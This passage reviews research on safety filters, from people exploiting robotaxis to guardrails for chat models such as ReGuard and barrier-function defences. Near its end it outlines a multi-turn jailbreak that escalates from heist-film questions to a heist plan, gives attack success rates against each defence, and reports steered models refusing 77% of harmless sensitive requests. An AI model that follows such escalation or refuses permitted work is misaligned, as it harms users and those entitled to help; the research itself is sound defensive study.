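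Other experiments suggest that people feel freer to exploit machines than other people. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) found that people expected AI agents to be as cooperative as humans but cooperated less with them, and felt guilty only about exploiting humans. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States play the same games. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, but the Japanese cooperated equally with both. A designer who uses recordings from one country to set a bound on human behaviour may therefore misjudge how people in another will adapt.

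People's willingness to cooperate also depends on how the machine behaves. In an experiment with 1,152 participants, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared selfish, unconditionally cooperative and fair AI agents that could talk to their partners. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation from people as people give each other.

### Evidence from the road

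Driverless cars now meet enough traffic to test this outside the laboratory. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses recordings published by Waymo to compare 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars. Drivers left a median gap of 7.58 metres when cutting in ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. The difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds.

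The paper offers three possible explanations. Drivers may exploit a car that they know will not contest the gap, or they may trust it to brake reliably. Even if people have not changed their behaviour, Waymo cars leave more room in front, which may create openings that a human driver would have closed.

Other figures in the study make the shorter gaps look less alarming. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of a Waymo, at 9.1% of cases compared with 14.4%. The median driver cutting in was also 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing. A driver who is pulling away needs less room, though the researchers read the speed difference as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them.

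Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, analysed 7,636 lane changes from the same Waymo dataset and found little sign of exploitation. They classed 61% of human drivers who moved in ahead of a Waymo as "cooperative" (gentler) rather than "defective" (more abrupt), compared with 57% of those who moved in ahead of another human. Only about 4% of the situations were social dilemmas for the driver changing lanes, and 11% for the one behind. When they simulated repeated encounters using payoffs estimated from the data, cooperation rose over time, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues predict. However, they warn that the dataset contains inaccuracies and present their work mainly as a method, so neither study settles the matter.

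People who live among driverless cars describe both being more cautious around them and taking advantage of them. In *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 residents of American cities. Nineteen mentioned being more cautious around the cars, and 17 mentioned waiting to let them pass. Ten mentioned people taking advantage of the cars, for instance by cutting them off or stepping out in front of them. "It has gotten really fun to play with them," said one resident, who would wait until the last second and then step off the kerb. These counts show how many people mentioned each behaviour, not how often it happens, but a filter's assumption has to cover people who step out as well as those who hold back.

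Some people come close to a car without trying to exploit it. University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026) describes an augmented-reality study comparing how runners and walkers cross in front of driverless cars. According to GB News' *Self-driving cars risk blind spot for vulnerable road users*, runners were less likely than walkers to slow down or stop, and virtual cars hit some of them as they tried to keep up their pace. A filter that assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second does not cover these runners.

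### Judging one encounter or the whole population

Supporters of the worst-case assumption can point out that it already covers people who adapt, as long as they stay within the designer's bounds. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) makes the same point, and Bajcsy and Fisac stress that they model the person's worst-case behaviour rather than using a statistically calibrated model. A statistical model can fail once the machine changes what people do, as with the delivery robot at the doorway.

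A car could instead sometimes refuse to give way, to teach drivers not to count on it yielding, but it might then hit someone it could have avoided. That would be hard to defend to the person harmed, because the benefit goes to other people in later encounters and depends on a model of how drivers learn that may be wrong. The evidence so far is mostly of people gaining a few seconds or metres, and neither of the two studies of Waymo's recordings measured whether crashes increased.

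Critics reply that a guarantee for each encounter does not make the road safe. Suppose people break the assumption in 10 of every million encounters, and one in ten of those violations ends in a crash, which gives one crash per million encounters. A more cautious filter might halve the share of violations that end in a crash. But if people respond by breaking the assumption three times as often, there will be 1.5 crashes per million encounters, even though the proof is still valid.

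An overly cautious machine can also do harm without being involved in a crash. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece, argues that people exploiting robotaxis' caution will make them less profitable and slow their spread, leaving cities less safe than if the cars were common. A person can also hold up a car's passengers by stepping off the kerb to stop it, deliberately causing a version of the freezing robot problem.

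The two sides disagree less if something other than a risk of collision can deter people. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, people learn to give way because the car sometimes ignores its safety distance. In the bridge game, they learned because bullying delayed them. A designer can put that second kind of response in the task policy and leave the filter on, so that the car insists on its right of way only when the filter allows it. The car then keeps its guarantee for every encounter and still gives people less to gain from pushing in.

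This may be harder on a street than in a game. Cooper and colleagues' participants met the same car 20 times, and it kept a record of what they had done. A pedestrian who steps in front of one robotaxi may never meet that car again, so the next car could respond only if the whole fleet could recognise the pedestrian. Otherwise, the only options are for the task policy to make pushing in less rewarding at the time or for the city to penalise it.

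## Safety filters for AI assistants that talk and act

Bajcsy and Fisac argue in *Human-AI Safety* that engineers can treat a conversation as a controlled system, like the car approaching a traffic jam. In their example, a child who is home alone asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot tells the child to pour kernels into a bowl, cover it and microwave it for four minutes. No single message looks dangerous, but a metal bowl can spark and start a fire. The chatbot has to rule out metal before the child starts the microwave, just as the car has to brake while it still has room to stop. A filter would do this by changing "take a bowl" to "take a microwave-safe bowl".

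How early the warning has to come depends on what the child may do:

| Allowed responses | Latest message that can carry the warning |
|---|---|
| The child does only what the latest message asks | The one that gives the heating time |
| The child may run ahead but heeds warnings | The first reply |
| The child may ignore warnings | None |

In the last case, the conversation starts outside the maximal safe set, because no message is certain to prevent the fire.

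Bajcsy and Fisac separate people's *values*, which an AI system should serve as well as it can, from their critical *needs*, which it must never violate. The filter deals only with needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined.

### State, actions and failures in a conversation

The full state has three parts: the world (which bowl is in the microwave), the person's mind (what the child knows and intends) and the AI's internal representation of the interaction. The AI has direct access only to its own representation, z, so the filter works on that. For a chatbot, z can be the list of numbers into which a language model encodes the conversation so far. It changes according to

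z' = f(z, a, h, o),

where a is the AI's action, h is the person's response and o is anything else the AI observes, such as a camera image. The action may be a sentence or an online operation, and the response may be a typed reply or something the person does, such as buying a product.

The set of allowed human actions, H(z), depends on the AI's representation, z. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a designer might exclude reckless behaviour, in which people do something harmful even though, according to z, they know the consequences. If the AI warns a child about microwaving metal, and z then includes the child's knowledge of the danger, the analysis no longer has to cover the child microwaving a metal bowl anyway.

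The true failure set contains the states of the world and the person in which a critical need is violated. An AI system cannot always detect such a violation. A driving assistant can detect a collision, but a chatbot that makes a racist remark may not detect how it affected the user. The filter therefore uses an *inferred failure set*, F_AI, which contains the representations from which the AI infers that a failure may have occurred.

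Designers could specify failures through general rules or users' statements, for example about an allergy. An AI might also infer a user's needs from their behaviour, or draw on the common sense that language models learn in training. When Bajcsy and Fisac gave GPT-4 the popcorn conversation, its output included a warning that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. They call such examples anecdotal evidence.

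### The game and its theorem

The safety analysis is the same game as for robots, with an imaginary opponent choosing the person's responses and a margin ℓ(z) that is negative inside F_AI. To compute the value V, Bajcsy and Fisac propose the recursion

V(z) = max over a of min over h in H(z) of min{ ℓ(z), E[V(f(z, a, h, o))] },

where E is the average over the observations o that the AI may receive.

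Their theorem adapts the general filter theorem and needs the same missing condition. If the monitor accepts the fallback in the starting representation, z never enters F_AI, whatever the task policy proposes and whichever allowed responses the person gives.

This guarantee is about the AI's representation, z, and it protects the person only under further conditions. Bajcsy and Fisac interpret z as encoding a set of situations the AI considers possible. The real situation must always be in that set, and z must count as a failure whenever any situation in the set is one. Nothing guarantees that a language model's internal representation meets these conditions. If the model encodes the child's metal bowl only as "a bowl", the kitchen can burn while z stays outside F_AI. If an AI recognises no harm at all, F_AI is empty and the theorem holds trivially.

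The monitor also has to judge the fallback correctly, but in practice it would be a learned network with the errors that learned value functions have. The person's real responses also have to lie in the assumed set H(z). Because learned models are approximate, Bajcsy and Fisac expect designers to be limited to statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for rare events with severe consequences.

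### Why an average is not enough

The recursion averages over observations, but the theorem is meant to guarantee safety at every step. Suppose a bowl is already in the microwave, and the assistant will see it through the child's phone camera only after sending its next message. The assistant assigns a 90% probability to the bowl being glass and 10% to it being metal. Telling the child to press start has a value of 1 if the bowl is glass and −5 if it is metal. The average is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the recursion classifies the message as safe even though it has a 10% chance of causing a fire.

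The average does not measure the risk either. If the value with a glass bowl were 0.5 instead of 1, the average would be −0.05 and the filter would reject the message, even though the probability of a fire would be the same.

To match the theorem, the designer has to replace the average with the minimum over every observation the AI could receive. The message then has a value of −5, so the filter makes the assistant ask about the bowl first. But taking the minimum requires a bound on observations as well as on responses, and an assistant that browses the web can observe pages that anyone can write. A designer who cannot justify such a bound can aim for a small probability of failure instead, but then has to compute that probability, not an average margin.

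The theorem allows any monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback will work. But the "perfect" filter that Bajcsy and Fisac derive from the recursion meets this condition only if the AI can predict its observations exactly.

### Training a guardrail that steers

Most guardrails for language models block messages they classify as harmful. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, point out that refusing is not always safe. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, a guardrail that blocks its output causes a crash. The team therefore built ReGuard, a filter with a fallback as well as a monitor.

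ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained further by reinforcement learning in a simulator. A language model normally scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) by how well it continues the text. Training turns these scores into safety values, which estimate how far the system can stay from failure after choosing each token. The failure margin, such as the distance to an obstacle, comes from the simulated outcome rather than the wording of the answer. It changes only when the model finishes its answer and the simulation advances.

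The model can choose among 128,256 tokens, and training it purely for safety tends to produce gibberish. Developers usually prevent this by penalising the model for drifting from its original scores. Here the penalty would shift the safety values, whose sign has to separate safe from unsafe, so Pandya and colleagues instead restrict the choice to tokens to which the original model gives a high probability. When ReGuard writes whole sentences, they also add the original model's scores to the safety values.

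Their value function maximises over the AI's actions but averages over what happens next, so even an exact solution would not protect against the worst allowed response. They say they offer no formal guarantee and suggest adding a statistical one afterwards, for example with conformal prediction.

### Results in driving and shopping

In the driving test, a car moves at a constant speed along a track with two round obstacles. It cannot brake. At each step, the model reads a description of the scene and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The researchers first let each guardrail drive by itself:

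| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Model trained on single answers, marked against that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on single answers, marked by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

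Three other untrained models reached the goal in 22% to 23% of runs. Newer models may do much better, so the comparison mainly supports training on outcomes rather than on another model's evaluation of each answer.

ReGuard's monitor overestimated how reliable its fallback was. Of the actions after which the fallback failed, the monitor flagged only 56% as unsafe. A filter that passes the other 44% cannot support an induction proof, even though it improves the average result.

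Pandya and colleagues then used the same guardrail, ReGuard, without retraining, to filter three Llama models of increasing size. They compared it with a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, that they had retrained to predict whether the next step would end in failure. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with every model. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm, and a real car cannot stop that way. Adding a separately trained recovery policy to the classifier helped little, even when that policy drove well by itself. The classifier looked only one step ahead, so its alarms often came too late for the car to steer away.

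In the shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five, but with only eight carts, this difference is weak evidence that ReGuard is better than they are.

### Giving advice to a simulated driver

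In the third test, ReGuard could only advise the driver, as the chatbot in the popcorn example advises the child. Another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, played the driver. One version of the driver had no special instructions, while the other followed advice only if it sounded urgent and otherwise did the opposite.

When ReGuard gave advice only if the driver's intended action looked dangerous, the ordinary driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, and the stubborn driver's from 67.8% to 57.1%. It intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the stubborn one. When it gave advice at every step, the stubborn driver still failed in 46.5% of runs, compared with 56.7% with advice from the untrained version of the same small model.

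The adviser's prompt included the correct steering action, so the adviser did not have to work out what to recommend. For the stubborn driver, the prompt also included the fact that only urgent advice would work. The test therefore measures how well ReGuard can persuade one fixed language model, not how well it understands danger or people. A real driver who heard urgent warnings at most steps might soon start ignoring them, but the simulated driver cannot learn to do that.

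Bajcsy and Fisac warn that persuasion is also a risk, because others could use the same methods to build systems that steer people into decisions against their own interests. They hope that planning for every plausible response, rather than for the most likely one, will make safety filters harder to misuse in this way.

### Filtering the user's side of a conversation

Some users try to get harmful answers through a multi-turn jailbreak, in which each question goes only slightly further than the last. A user might first ask why heist films are appealing, then how the characters plan, and finally for a heist plan. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) apply a barrier function to such conversations in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*. One network learns how a numerical state changes with each question and answer. Another uses this state and the next question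 to predict whether the answer would be unsafe. If so, the filter blocks the question.

Hu and colleagues prove that a conversation stays safe if the barrier condition holds now and after every question the user might reasonably ask next. They treat the learned dynamics as exact in the proof, and they acknowledge that the set of possible questions is hard to define. For training, they assume that questions from known attack methods are the worst anyone could ask. In operation, the filter doesn't need a set of possible questions, because it can block any question. The user is then like a pilot whose commands pass through the filter, but protection depends on how accurately the network judges each question.

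The filter cut the success rate of one attack method against GPT-4o from 60% to 3.5%, and of another from 56.5% to 26%. At the same setting, it also blocked harmless questions, which lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 66% to 47%. A milder setting lowered the score by less than two points but let more attacks through.

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested this filter on Llama-3.1-8B while evaluating a defence of their own. Its performance varied greatly between attack methods:

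| Attack method | Attacks that succeeded without a filter | With the barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| ICON | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| X-Teaming | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 98.3% | 87.4% |

The theorem does not rule out such results, because it holds only for questions in the assumed set and only if the networks are correct. A user can try another style of attack if one fails.

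### Filtering the text as a model writes it

Other researchers apply the filter to each token. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat the model's internal activations as the state and the user's prompt as the starting point. A learned value function predicts whether the text will turn offensive if the model continues without intervention. If the value is too low, the filter tries small random changes to the state and keeps the one with the highest value.

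The version trained with reinforcement learning gave a warning an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the text became offensive. Across five language models, it made 54% to 85% of otherwise offensive texts inoffensive. With one of them, Llama 2, it flagged 98% of the texts that would have become offensive, but also a quarter of the harmless ones.

The failure set is whatever text a classifier trained on tweets labels offensive. Advice to microwave a metal bowl contains no offensive words, so it would probably pass. Inoffensive text can also be nonsense. In one example, the steered model generates text telling readers to put themselves "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The method includes people only as writers of the prompt, so the value function cannot account for what they do after reading the answer.

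Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, learn barrier functions that separate the internal states of safe and unsafe answers. They can train a separate function b_k for each type of harm and combine them into

B = −(1/κ)·ln( Σ exp(−κ·b_k) ),

where κ is a positive number. B is never larger than the smallest b_k, so keeping B non-negative satisfies every condition at once. Combining functions for 14 types of harm reduced the share of harmful answers from 22.8% to 0.9% in one small model. A formula gives the correction directly, which takes 2.4 milliseconds per token.

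Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition for B, so the state stays in the learned safe set or moves back towards it. The proof assumes that the state moves exactly as the filter directs over one small step, but the language model computes a new state by itself at the next token. The result is therefore local, and they state that it gives no strict worst-case guarantee for the text.

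The defence's success depended heavily on the type of attack. In tests on four language models, nine standard attack methods succeeded in at most 1.3% of cases on average. An attack that adapts to the defence succeeded in 1.6% of cases with one model but in 20%, 25% and 53% with the others. Stronger steering can make adaptive attacks succeed less often but also make the model refuse more harmless requests. At the strongest setting, adaptive attacks on the smallest model succeeded in under 3% of cases, but the model refused 77% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, up from 28% without steering.

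### Can anyone bound what people do with words?

The argument for the human–AI filter is that better models of people could replace the rigid bounds of earlier filters. Generative models trained on vast records of what people write and do can now simulate conversations, and have played the strategy game Diplomacy without other players being able to tell them from a human. Bajcsy and Fisac propose using such a model to generate many different replies to a planned message, including hostile ones, and constructing H(z) from those replies.

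A robust filter does not require the probability of each response, so H(z) can include the unusual behaviour of people who are rare in the training data. A second AI can also learn to search for the most damaging responses within the bound, so the filter does not depend on a fixed list of responses. The bound should improve as models improve.

A sceptic can reply that language has no physical limit comparable to a person's top walking speed. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word replies, and the harm often depends on what people do after reading an answer. If the set of assumed behaviour includes everything people are physically able to do, no message about popcorn is safe, since a child can ignore it. A useful bound therefore has to rest on what people will understand, believe and want, which no physical law limits.

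Simulated replies are weak evidence for such a bound. If a model plays the child 3,000 times and never starts the microwave too early, we can be 95% confident that the simulated child would do so in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but real children may behave in ways the model never produces. Rare responses also matter when a chatbot has many users. Bajcsy and Fisac mention that ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users within about a year. If each user had one relevant conversation a week, a one-in-a-million response would occur about 100 times a week.

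The sceptic's argument is strongest for people who look for weaknesses in the filter, as the uneven results against jailbreaks suggest. It is weaker for ordinary users, since a filter based on an imperfect set of responses can still prevent many accidents. But a measured reduction in accidents does not justify a guarantee for every allowed response unless someone can show that real responses stay within the set.

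Safety is easier to guarantee when the machine itself takes the last step before the harm. For example, a filter that refuses every checkout above 50 dollars can keep a shopping agent within that budget whatever the user types. The designer has to ensure that the agent reads the total correctly and that every purchase passes through the filter, but does not have to assume any limit on what the user types. Refusing is a safe fallback here, unlike in the car or in Pandya and colleagues' shopping test, where checkout came after a fixed number of steps. The popcorn chatbot would need control of the microwave to block the harm in this way.
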